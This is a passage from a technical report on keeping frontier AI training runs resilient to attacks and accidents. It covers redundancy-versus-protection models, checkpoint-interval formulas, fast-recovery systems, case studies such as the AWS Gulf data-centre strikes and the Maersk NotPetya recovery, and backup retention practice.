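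Hausken also finds that, other things being equal, a defender does better to duplicate each component than to duplicate the whole system. Suppose resuming a run requires both a checkpoint and a decryption key, there are two copies of each, and each copy has an independent 20% chance of being lost. The chance of being unable to resume is 13% if each key opens only one of the checkpoints, but 8% if either key opens either checkpoint.

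### Baran's communications network

Reliability engineers quantified redundancy long before the contest models appeared. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Paul Baran of RAND, an American research organisation, studied how several hundred military communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack. He counted a station as surviving only if it was intact and still connected to the largest group of intact stations. He defined the *redundancy level* as the number of links divided by the smallest number that could connect all the stations.

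Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations. At a redundancy level of about three, almost all the stations that survived even a very heavy attack could still reach one another, and further links added little. The network held up well until the attack reached a certain strength and deteriorated quickly beyond that. With every station intact, links that were out of service half the time caused little harm.

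A moderate amount of redundancy in the links preserved communication, as extra copies preserve a checkpoint, but it didn't protect the stations themselves. If each station had a 50% chance of destruction, only about half survived, however well the network connected them.

Baran also compared giving each pair of stations three separate paths chosen in advance with letting messages take any path that still existed after the attack. The fixed paths did much worse, even when stations and links were only slightly unreliable. A recovery plan that names three fallback sites has a similar weakness.

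### Failures that hit every copy

All of these calculations assume that copies fall independently. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, already made this a condition: adding elements one at a time can bring an exponential payoff, but only if the disturbance is roughly independent for each. A common-cause failure breaks the condition. If one has probability c and takes every copy with it, the chance of total loss is

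c + (1 − c) × v^N

With c = 10%, the chance of losing all five copies rises from 13% to about 22%, and adding copies cannot bring it below 10%. If the defender's budget doubled to 20, the best plan would be eleven copies. The independent part of the risk would then fall to less than 0.1%, but the total would still be just over 10%.

Halving c to 5% lowers the total risk at five copies from 22% to 17.5%. That reduction is worth almost 0.9 of the 5 units the defender spends on protecting the copies. Halving c is therefore worthwhile if, for example, it only requires moving one copy to a separate administrator account. It becomes more worthwhile as the number of copies grows, because c then makes up more of the remaining risk. For a developer with cheap checkpoints, c makes up nearly all of it.

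Hausken advises treating parts that depend strongly on one another as a single larger component. If one account can erase three of five backups, the developer has at most three independent copies. If each still has a 67% probability of being lost, the chance of total loss is 30%, more than twice what it would be with five independent copies.

Identical copies also share design faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) report wide agreement that tolerating such faults may take some diversity, such as different software doing the same job. They report less agreement on whether to tolerate design faults at all rather than prevent them. Soikkeli, Casale and colleagues model companies' servers, comparing redundancy with and without diversity by the cost of downtime during an attack, and separately check whether the company can afford the redundancy. For a developer, diversity also means maintaining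 and testing a second storage system that it may never need.

### How steepness changes the number of copies

The examples so far used m = 1. The next table keeps both budgets at 10 and the price at 1, with no common-cause failure.

| Steepness m | Best number of copies | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 13% |
| 2 | 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 2 | 57% |
| 10 | 1 | 74% |

The defender pays for both copies and protection out of one budget, so it always has less to spend on each contest than an equally rich attacker. Even a small disadvantage is serious in a steep contest, so the defender should then buy fewer copies and protect each one better. Steepness helps a defender who is richer than the attacker. If the defender has a budget of 20 and the attacker has 10, raising the steepness m from 1 to 4 cuts the lowest achievable chance of total loss from about 0.09% to 0.008%.

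Dispersal can also change m. Hausken and Levitin argue that it lowers m because distance makes a concerted attack harder and chance plays a larger part in attacks on small targets. If the attacker has twice the defender's resources, lowering m from 2 to 1 cuts the probability that an element falls from 80% to 67%, which is one way that splitting up compute can help. But if the defender has 3 units of resources and the attacker has 2, the same change raises the probability from 31% to 40%. Dispersal may also raise m, for instance by making the sites more visible or accessible.

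Hausken and Levitin illustrate steepness with military history. Trenches and machine guns made it hard for either side to gain an advantage in the First World War, while tanks and aircraft magnified an advantage in force in the Second. These examples don't give a value for m, and Hausken calls finding the right one an important empirical issue. A plan with three to five copies is reasonable if m is between 1 and 2. If m could be as high as 5, the defender should look for a better option than spreading protection evenly.

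The defender could protect only some elements and keep the attacker from knowing which, as in *Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements* (Levitin and Hausken, 2010). Suppose m = 5 and the defender buys five copies but spends all its remaining money on protecting one of them. An attacker who spreads 10 units evenly destroys the other four, but the chance of losing all five is only 1%, compared with 57% at best under even protection. The plan depends on secrecy, because an attacker who learned which copy was protected and concentrated on it would succeed about 97% of the time. At m = 1, even if the secret holds, the chance of total loss is 29%, compared with 13% for even protection.

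Decoys work in a similar way. *Redundancy vs. Protection vs. False Targets for Systems Under Attack* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) adds decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real elements. In the basic example, five decoys costing 0.2 each would lower the chance of losing all five copies from 13% to 5%. If the attacker recognised every decoy, the chance would rise to 19%, because the decoys used up money that could have gone to protection. Xiao and Peng let the attacker detect each decoy with some probability, and as that probability rises, the best plan has fewer decoys and more real elements. A fake storage server may be convincing, but a training site would be harder to fake because the decoy would have to appear to draw as much power as a town.

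### Accidents and repeated attacks

Some copies will fail by accident rather than through an attack. Levitin and Hausken consider accidents and attacks together in *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts*. Some protection works against both, but some works against only one. A sprinkler system, for example, does little against a saboteur with a password. The order of events also matters, because an attacker who strikes after an accident can see what it destroyed and concentrate on the rest.

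Suppose a flood destroys two of the five copies in the basic example. An attacker who doesn't know this and still spreads its effort over all five has a 30% chance of destroying the remaining three. If it knows and concentrates on those three, its chance rises to 46%. Baran similarly noted that expected losses from attacks and ordinary breakdowns can be added together only if the enemy doesn't know which elements are already out of service. A developer therefore has a security reason to keep failed backups secret and replace them quickly.

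The risk of accidents is also a reason to keep slightly more copies. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of an accident before the attack, and the attacker sees which copies had accidents, the chance of total loss is 20% with either five or six copies. Without accidents, five copies were slightly safer than six.

An attacker can improve its chance of destroying every copy by splitting its effort between two attacks. *Parallel systems under two sequential attacks with contest intensity variation* (Levitin and Hausken, 2013) models an attacker who observes which elements survive the first attack and aims the second at those. In the basic example, two attacks of 5 units each would destroy all five copies 41% of the time, compared with 13% for a single attack of 10 units. If the defender could restore all five copies and their protection between the attacks, the figure would be 6%. Recopying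 a surviving checkpoint may take hours, while replacing a site may take months, so quick restoration is more useful for protecting information than for protecting compute.

The basic model also leaves out the time it takes to build redundancy. In *Optimal resource distribution between protection and redundancy*, Mo, Xie and Levitin (2015) let the defender choose how quickly to build extra components so as to minimise the chance of destruction over a whole period. A second site that opens in month five of a six-month run gives no protection for the first four months, so money spent early may do more good protecting the first site.

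### Would an attacker spread its effort evenly?

Most of the examples assume that the attack is spread evenly. In 2010 the economists Kovenock and Roberson criticised Hausken's work on this point. They argued that an even spread by both sides is a stable outcome only under restrictive conditions, and that several papers had wrongly taken it for granted. Hausken's reply, *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (2010), has the same title as the original paper. It answered that the original had already stated the condition, which is that both sides expect to gain from taking part. Hausken agreed that researchers had almost entirely overlooked the case where this condition fails and each side does better to randomise.

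The dispute makes little difference to the advice on backups, because an attacker who must destroy every equally protected copy does best by spreading its effort evenly, however steep the contest is. For compute, the dispute can matter a great deal. Suppose five equal sites have 4 units of protection each, the attacker has 10 units of effort, and the contest is steep (m = 5). On average, attacking all five sites evenly destroys 3% of the capacity, while concentrating on two destroys 30%. A developer that tested its plan only against an even attack would underestimate the damage by a factor of ten.

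Some evidence suggests that people concentrate their attacks even when they shouldn't. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* reports a laboratory experiment in which the defender had to hold every target. When the outcome of each contest depended partly on luck, the theory predicted attacks on all the targets, but the attackers typically went after only one. After such an attack, a developer with five checkpoints would still have four, but a developer whose run needs all five of its sites would have to stop.

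## Setting the checkpoint interval when failures may be deliberate

However many copies of the latest checkpoint survive an attack, the developer still has to repeat the training done since it was saved. Saving more often reduces that loss, but each save takes time away from training. Engineers have had a formula for balancing the two since 1974, but it assumes that failures happen at random, and an attacker may be able to choose when to cause one.

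### The classical rule

Let C be the time for which a save holds up training, F the average time between failures and T the time between saves. Saving takes up a share C/T of the run. A random failure falls on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, so repeated work takes up a share T/(2F). Together,

overhead = C/T + T/(2F)

A longer interval shrinks the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

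T = √(2CF)

If a save takes 60 seconds and the run fails every 3 hours, the best interval is 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The overhead is then about 10.5%, half of it for saving and half for repeated work. Restart time adds to this, but it doesn't depend on the interval, so it doesn't change which interval is best.

Young published this rule in 1974, Daly refined it in 2006, and developers still use it. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model whose developers saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. The rule gives that interval if, for example, a run fails twice a day and each save takes 1.6 minutes.

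According to *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, the classical rule holds when repeated work is the main loss. When restarts take up more time than repeated work, a formula that includes the restart time applies instead. With a failure every 18 minutes, one-minute saves and ten-minute restarts, that formula gives an interval of 8.6 minutes, while the classical rule gives 6. An error of this size does little harm, since even doubling or halving the best interval raises the overhead by only a quarter, from 10.5% to 13.2% in the example.

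### An attacker who picks the moment

The classical rule has no attacker in it, so the following extension is derived here and not taken from a published source. The worst moment for a failure is just before a save, when it destroys a whole interval of work instead of half. If every failure comes at that moment, the overhead becomes C/T + T/F, and the best interval is

T = √(CF)

With the same numbers, that is 805 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and the overhead is about 15%.

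| Interval | Overhead if failures are random | Overhead if every failure comes just before a save |
|---|---|---|
| 19 minutes | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| 13 minutes | 11.2% | 14.9% |

An attacker's good timing adds 4 or 5 percentage points to the overhead, and changing the interval recovers less than one of them. The right-hand column is also an extreme case, since it assumes eight perfectly timed attacks a day and no accidental failures. With one such attack a day on top of the ordinary faults, the best interval is 17 minutes and the overhead is 11.8%. If the developer ignored the attacker and kept the interval at 19 minutes, the overhead would be 11.9%.

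In practice, the timing of a stop affects how much work is lost, although the best evidence comes from people trying to limit the damage. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines 23 abnormal stops in a training project on 504 GPUs. When operators ended a run, they often did so soon after a checkpoint and lost only three to six minutes of work. When a run failed unexpectedly later in the interval, two to three hours of work were lost.

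An attacker who can't tell when saves happen can't time a failure to do more damage than a random fault would, so the schedule is worth keeping secret. Making the schedule irregular doesn't help against an attacker who can see the saves, because the attacker can wait until a long time has passed since the last one.

A checkpoint consists of thousands of pieces on different machines, and Borrill (2026), in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, warns that a crash during a save can leave some pieces new and others old. Resuming from such a mixture is not a valid step of the training algorithm. Borrill calculates that if 4,000 pieces each save correctly 99.99% of the time, all of them do so in only 67% of attempts. This assumes that failures are independent. If pieces tend to fail together, complete saves would be more common. Either way, the developer should keep the previous checkpoint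 until every piece of the new one is in place.

### How often real runs fail

The last column of this table applies the classical rule to several real runs, assuming that each save takes 60 seconds.

| Run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Lowest overhead with 60-second saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run in *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 56 hours | 2% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 12 hours | 5% |
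| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 6 hours | 8% |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3 hours | 10% |
| Meta, later recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 11% |
| Meta, largest cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 33% |

The Llama 3 row uses the 419 unexpected interruptions. *R2CC* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 466 interruptions, or one every 2.7 hours.

The ByteDance rows come from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the ByteRobust system. The paper lists 175 incidents in a three-month run and 125 in a one-month run, including restarts engineers made to change code or data. The ByteRobust total of about 44,000 failures, mentioned earlier, comes from 778,135 separate jobs.

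The last two rows come from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and was productive 95% to 97% of the time. With eight GPUs to a server, the same rate on 100,000 GPUs would mean an interruption every 50 minutes, not the 18 they report. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is safer to treat it as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

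At that scale a restart takes about 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. This figure is too high because it leaves out work repeated after each failure. Meta's system writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. If the run had to return to that checkpoint after each failure, it would usually fail again before reaching the next one.

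### Making saves almost free

At the best interval, the classical overhead is √(2C/F), where C is the time to save a checkpoint and F is the mean time between failures. Cutting C to a hundredth therefore cuts the overhead to a tenth, a far larger reduction than adjusting the interval can achieve. *GoCkpt* (2025) also identifies the time taken to save and load checkpoints, rather than the interval, as the bottleneck.

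The main technique is asynchronous saving. In a conventional save, all the GPUs stop while they write their state to storage. In an asynchronous save, each GPU copies its state into its machine's main memory and continues computing while the machine passes the copy on. C then includes only the time the GPUs spend waiting.

A copy in the same machine is lost if that machine fails, so several systems also place one in a neighbour's memory. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHOENIX*, do this at every training step:

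1. Each GPU copies its share of the weights and optimizer state into its own machine's memory while it computes.
2. The machine sends the optimizer state to a neighbour. It doesn't send the weights, because other machines already hold identical ones for their own slices of the data.
3. Before the next update changes anything, the GPU waits until the neighbour's copy is complete. The previous copy stays intact until then, which deals with Borrill's problem of half-finished saves.

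On clusters of up to 512 GPUs, Xie and colleagues found no consistent slowdown from this copying. ByteRobust works in a similar way. In tests on 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs, it held up training for at most 0.04 seconds per save, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a conventional save. Saving at every step with ByteRobust slowed training by less than 0.9%.

The benefit of copying to memory depends on doing it while the GPUs keep computing. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight recovery methods across seven ways of dividing up the training, using eight GPUs. Its version of memory copying made every GPU wait. Copying every 100 steps slowed training of a small model by 3.8%, compared with 0.5% for saving to disk, and copying at every step made training nearly five times slower. With larger states, the overhead of copying every 100 steps was between 14% and 176%. A developer should therefore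 measure the overhead on its own cluster before relying on a published figure.

Where saving at every step works, the attacker's timing makes little difference. Suppose a step takes 20 seconds, as on Meta's largest cluster, and the run fails every 3 hours. A random failure destroys 10 seconds of work on average, and a perfectly timed one destroys 20. Including 0.9% for the saves, the overhead is 1.0% with random failures and 1.1% with perfectly timed ones.

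### Shortening the restart

Once saves are this frequent, most of the remaining loss is restart time, which begins with detecting the failure. In the standard set-ups that Aljbab and Barrak tested, the surviving GPUs waited about 600 seconds for the dead one, because that is the default timeout in PyTorch, the training software. When they lowered the timeout to 30 seconds, detection took 30 seconds. For a run that fails every 3 hours, this change saves about 5% of the run. Restoring the small model from memory instead of disk saved only about a seventh of a second. ByteRobust checks the hardware directly and detects a lost GPU in 10 seconds and a dead network switch in 60.

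The next step is to find a replacement machine. At Meta, asking the company's cloud to restart the whole job could take up to five minutes, and keeping a few machines on standby removed most of that delay. ByteRobust keeps enough standby machines to cover 99% of its expected simultaneous failures, or four for a job on 1,024 machines. An attack that disabled 50 machines would leave the job waiting for 46 replacements.

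*Hot-swapping* replaces a failed machine without ending the job. In PHOENIX, the healthy machines pause, a spare joins them, and they rebuild their network connections. The spare copies the weights from a machine that holds the same ones and the optimizer state from the failed machine's neighbour. Training then resumes from the last completed step. Xie and colleagues report that recoveries took under 40 seconds, compared with 150 seconds for an ordinary restart, and that total recovery time fell nineteenfold over a simulated run of 2.4 days. But the ordinary system in that comparison saved only every 2.9 hours, whereas the classical rule calls for saving about every 23 minutes.

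Recovery in PHOENIX took 17 seconds on 32 GPUs and 30 seconds on 512, and rebuilding the connections accounted for most of the increase. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. A frontier developer should test a swap at full size before expecting it to take 40 seconds.

*In-place recovery* avoids the swap when the hardware still works. In Leto, Kim and colleagues' system, a separate process on each machine owns the memory that holds the model, so the model survives if the training program crashes. A second training program waits on the same GPUs with its connections already prepared. After a crash, it takes over the surviving state and repeats at most the interrupted step. Leto also stores error-correcting data in main memory that it can use to rebuild damaged parts of the model.

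On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing system on each task. With a failure every 10 minutes, training was productive 91% to 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues only simulated training on 131,072 GPUs, where the productive share was about 95% for Leto and 83% to 85% for the alternative. These figures assume that the hardware survives every failure. If the hardware never survives, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints and performs slightly worse than the alternative.

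Some network faults don't require a restart. The R2CC library of Wang and colleagues moves traffic from a failed network card to the others in the same server and resends only the unfinished part. In tests with four servers and simulations of up to 1,024 GPUs, this slowed training by less than 1.1%. The method needs at least one working path, so it can handle a cut cable but not the loss of a building's whole network.

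Few of these tests cover several failures at once, though an attack is more likely than an accident to cause them. Aljbab and Barrak crashed two GPUs at the same time and found that most set-ups stopped permanently, including one that kept two spare copies of the state. The copies survived, but the remaining processes could not rebuild their connections. Only a loosely coupled design, in which each GPU exchanges results with a few neighbours, recovered reliably. The experiment was small, and most of the paper's restore times are calculated lower bounds. Still, the result is a good reason to rehearse losing several machines at once.

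### Why ordinary faults pay for this defence

Even without an attacker, a 90-day run that fails every 3 hours has 720 failures. With 60-second saves and 10-minute restarts, it loses about 16% of its time: 10.5% to saving and repeated work, and 5.6% to restarts. With saves at every step and 40-second restarts, it loses about 1.4%, a difference of roughly 13 days.

Suppose an attacker also crashes one machine every day, always at the worst moment. On the slow system, each attack destroys up to 19 minutes of work and restarting takes another 10, which adds up to almost two days over the whole run. On the fast system, each attack wastes about a minute, or an hour and a half in total. Even with an attacker this persistent, the fast system saves less than two days beyond the 13 it saves from accidents, so the developer would buy it for the accidents alone.

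A security budget should therefore include only the cost of what developers add to fast restart to defend against attacks, such as extra standby machines, secrecy about the checkpoint schedule and rehearsals of larger failures. For the same reason, if a plan projects large benefits from better checkpointing against brief attacks, the baseline is probably a system that no frontier developer would run.

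This argument is strongest for clusters of up to about 32,000 GPUs, where ByteDance and Meta have kept large runs productive at least 95% of the time. At 100,000 GPUs, ordinary faults still waste a lot of training time, and Salpekar and colleagues turn to a design in which the rest of the run continues while one part restarts. There is even more incentive to solve the problem at that scale, but less evidence that anyone has done so.

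### Power cuts and lost sites

Copies in memory protect against the loss of a few machines. A site-wide power cut erases every copy at once, even if it damages no equipment, and a fire destroys the copies along with the machines. Xie and colleagues show how much shared causes of failure weaken the protection. If machines fail independently, the chance of losing both copies of any piece during a run of 100,000 steps is about 1 in 80,000. If whole groups of machines can fail together, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per step, the chance of loss rises to about 13%, even with the two copies in different groups. Adding a third copy in another group lowers the chance to about 1 in 80,000 again, but not if all three groups depend on the same power supply.

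After a site-wide power cut, the run has to return to the last checkpoint on permanent storage. Fast recovery can increase the work lost in such a cut, because it removes the everyday reason for making these checkpoints often. Kim and colleagues lengthen the interval between Leto's checkpoints by counting only the failures that require new hardware. If a developer applied the same logic to a site that accidentally loses all its machines once every 90 days, and each save took 60 seconds, the interval would be 8.5 hours. An attacker who cut the power just before a save would then destroy 8.5 hours of work.

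Avoiding this takes little training time if saves to permanent storage are asynchronous too. If each one holds up training for a second, saving every half hour adds 72 minutes over 90 days and limits the loss to half an hour. In a single well-timed power cut, these saves would avoid several times that much repeated work. Drives inside the machines are enough to protect the saves from a power cut, but protecting them from the destruction of the site requires copies elsewhere. Frequent saves also don't restore power and cooling. In the earlier example of a brief interruption, they would remove most of the six hours of repeated work but wouldn't shorten the six hours of restarting.

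### Corruption

Frequent saves don't help against silent corruption, because every checkpoint saved after the damage began contains it. Wan and colleagues point out that one machine's wrong result can spread to every other machine when they combine their updates. PHOENIX keeps only the latest complete copy and the one being written, so two steps after the corruption begins it has no clean state left. The number of old checkpoints a developer keeps therefore matters more against silent corruption than how often it saves.

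Xie and colleagues leave silent corruption to safeguards outside their fast-restart system, and Aljbab and Barrak tested theirs only on crashes. Even accidental corruption is hard to trace. In Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. At ByteDance, the chip maker's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of such faults. An attacker could make a subtler change than either company was looking for, and undoing it would require an older backup known to be clean.

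## Storing backups against destruction, corruption and theft

An attacker can destroy, corrupt or steal stored checkpoints, and the remedies conflict. Copies in several distant places protect against destruction but give a thief more places to break into. Copies that update within seconds limit the work lost in a fire, but corruption spreads to them just as quickly, so the developer also needs old copies that nobody can change.

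### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three *availability zones* with their own power, cooling and networking. According to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026), the zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can pass between them almost without delay. A customer who keeps a copy of their data in each zone can continue working if a fire destroys one zone.

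On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region within hours of each other. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that by that evening another strike near a data centre in Bahrain had put a zone there out of action. The explosions damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire suppression systems ruined more equipment. Several large UAE banks and the ride-hailing company Careem lost services. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* explains that AWS had designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone, not an attack on several.

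If each of the three zones had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a major failure on any given day, two of them would fail on the same day about once in 900 years. That figure doesn't hold in a war that can reach every zone, because the failures would no longer be independent.

On 3 March, AWS said that recovery in the UAE was making progress. But more strikes followed, and in April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. Morales's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* describes an internal AWS memo that gave no date for a return to normal. AWS later told its UAE customers that repairs would take several months and that they should restore inaccessible data from remote backups. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) adds that the risk of renewed fighting and a shortage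 of chips hindered repairs.

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the two UAE zones that drones had hit on the first day, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. A developer could have completed a 90-day training run twice in those 198 days, so for such a run a checkpoint stuck in a damaged zone is no more useful than a destroyed one.

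Most customers had moved elsewhere long before September. AWS said these customers restored backups or copied data that was still accessible (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Careem moved to other regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. In Bahrain, the second zone was lost weeks after the first, which gave customers time to copy data out of the zones that still worked.

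A developer should therefore start copying everything out of neighbouring sites as soon as one site is lost. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 14 terabytes, at 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and the optimizer state. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the developer can copy it out of the region in just over three hours, if they have already arranged storage at the other end.

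Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that AWS leaves its customers to arrange remote backups, and that data residency laws stopped some banks, hospitals and government agencies from moving their data abroad. A developer whose contracts or export licences restrict where the weights may go has to agree on a distant site before the run starts.

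How far away a backup needs to be depends on the event. Bahrain is several hundred kilometres from the UAE zones, yet a customer with one copy in Bahrain and another in an affected UAE zone would have lost both. A third copy on another continent would have survived. The connection to it would be slower, but that hardly matters for a file saved every half hour.

The strikes have also changed what the UAE plans to build. People briefed on the plans told Reuters that a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi will probably become a network of data centres across the country, with air defences, blast-resistant concrete and some underground halls. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) adds that the first gigawatt will probably go ahead as planned, with some extra protection. G42, the company leading the project, says work is on schedule. AWS's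 guards and fences were meant to stop intruders rather than missiles. Protection on the new scale will take years to build, whereas a developer can copy a checkpoint to another continent the same day.

### The Daejeon fire

On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while contractors were moving old lithium-ion batteries off the server floor. The fire burned for almost a day, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). Officials first counted 647 stopped systems. BEST Magazine reports that the fire destroyed 96 of them and that staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat. Officials later raised the total to 709, and 27% of the systems were working again by 9 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The last three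 came back on 29 December, and the government announced the full restoration the next day, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

All but one of the 96 destroyed systems had backed-up data, so lost data explains little of the delay. Most of them had nowhere to run. None of the 96 had a standby server ready to take over, and only 28 of the 647 did, according to figures from a member of parliament in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). In the delay formula, the backups kept the first term small but left the restart time at up to three months. A developer with perfect checkpoints but nowhere to load them would be in the same position.

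The exception was G-Drive, a shared drive that held 858 terabytes of work documents. About 191,000 officials lost their files. The government had made no outside copy because the drive was large and its storage slow. 858 terabytes is only the size of about 61 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. At $20 per terabyte per month, an assumed price close to what cloud companies charge, a second copy would have cost about $17,000 a month. Afterwards the National Assembly approved 343 billion won, roughly $240 million, to improve disaster recovery and gradually move the centre.

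### Maersk and the copies that erased one another

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program and wiped computers around the world. The shipping company Maersk was among the worst hit. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

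Maersk had recent backups of most servers but could not find one for its domain controllers, the servers that hold user accounts and control who may log in to what. It had about 150 worldwide, and each copied its data to the others so any one could replace the rest. The NotPetya malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the data to England by plane.

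Replication between live servers protects against the breakdown of any one server, but it gives an attacker who reaches one a route to the rest. The copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and a backup plan can keep a copy offline deliberately. Maersk's backups also missed a routine part of its systems, and an AI developer could make the same mistake. Its checkpoints are probably its best-protected files, but a restart also needs the training code, the cluster's configuration, the order of the training data and the accounts that let engineers log in.

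### How long to keep old checkpoints

After silent corruption, the work to redo is the time the damage went unnoticed, plus the gap between the last clean checkpoint and the start of the damage. If the developer has already deleted that checkpoint, it has to start again from the beginning. This gives a minimum for how long to keep copies:

time to keep copies = longest expected detection delay + interval between kept copies

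In the earlier example of a 90-day run, corruption began on day 40, the developer noticed it on day 60, and restarting took three days. The table shows how the delay depends on which checkpoints were still available, assuming the damage began just after the day-40 save.

| Checkpoints kept | Last clean checkpoint | Work to redo | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 14 days | none | 60 days | 63 days |
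| Last 21 days, one a day | day 40 | 20 days | 23 days |
| Whole run, one a week | day 35 | 25 days | 28 days |

Keeping copies for one more week saves 40 days of training. But the developer doesn't know the detection delay in advance, and storing them for twice the average delay is not enough. If monitoring has the same chance of finding the damage each day and takes ten days on average, about one delay in eight will exceed 20 days, and one in a hundred will exceed 44.

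Half-hourly checkpoints exist to limit the work lost in a crash, so a developer needs to keep them only for a day or so. It can then keep one checkpoint from each day for the whole run. Ninety daily checkpoints take up 1,260 terabytes, which would cost about $25,000 a month to store at the price assumed above. By the earlier estimate, a single day of Anthropic's final training runs costs about $7 million.

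The developer also has to find out when the damage began. With 60 daily checkpoints, it can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the last undamaged checkpoint, and repeat. Six tests are enough. In the example, they fall on days 30, 45, 37, 41, 39 and 40, and only the copies from days 45 and 41 are damaged. If each test misses damage 10% of the time, there is a 19% chance that the search ends on a damaged checkpoint. The developer can reduce this risk by testing the chosen copy again with a different method, or by going back a few extra days. Either precaution takes little time compared with redoing 20 days of work twice.

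Restoring an earlier checkpoint also fails if the cause of the damage remains. If the cause was tampered training data, a run that resumes from day 40 will train on the same data again, so the developer needs a clean copy of the data as well. An attacker who still has access can also corrupt the resumed run.

### Copies that nobody can change

An *offline* copy is kept on tape or drives disconnected from any network, so an intruder has to reach it physically. An *unalterable* copy stays online, but the storage system prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting it before a set date. It is quicker to restore than a tape and easier to keep up to date, but it depends on the storage company's software and on the security of the account that controls it. Slow monitoring can give a patient attacker time to wait, so the lock should last at least as long as the detection rule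 requires. In the example, a 14-day lock would have expired on every clean checkpoint.

Locking a file also preserves any damage already in it. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. If the developer stores the hashes where someone with access to the backups cannot edit them, it can tell whether a checkpoint has changed since it was saved. A hash cannot detect corruption that was already in the model when the run saved it.

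To check that a checkpoint is the correct result of training, the developer can *replay* part of the run. It loads an earlier checkpoint on different machines, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint with the same data and compares the results. With a save every half hour, replaying one randomly chosen interval a day takes about 2% of the run's compute. The first replay would expose a machine that miscalculates constantly, but a single change has only a 1 in 48 chance of falling in the interval chosen that day. Replay also needs software that gives identical results from identical inputs. Many large runs lack this because the order in which chips add numbers can vary, which changes the rounding. A subtle attack could then pass for rounding error.

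### Restore drills

A backup can stop working without anyone touching it, for example when an update to the training software changes the file format. Suppose changes like this break the restore process once a year on average. If nobody tests it for a year, the chance that it is broken at a random moment in that year is 37%. With a test every 30 days and prompt repairs, the chance falls to 4%. Extra copies don't help, because the same fault stops all of them from loading.

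A useful drill starts with empty machines and no access to the main site, so that the developer finds out if the decryption keys, or the instructions for using them, are stored only there. The developer should also use a different number of chips from the original run, since an attack may leave fewer, and record how long each stage takes. A small cluster is enough for most of this. Two hours on the full cluster would cost about $600,000 at the rate above, so the best time for a full rehearsal is before the run begins or when it has stopped for another reason.

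### Theft and the number of copies

Every measure so far adds copies, which lowers the risk of losing them all but raises the risk that one is stolen. Suppose a developer keeps a full copy at each of three sites, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost and an independent 10% chance of being stolen. The chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

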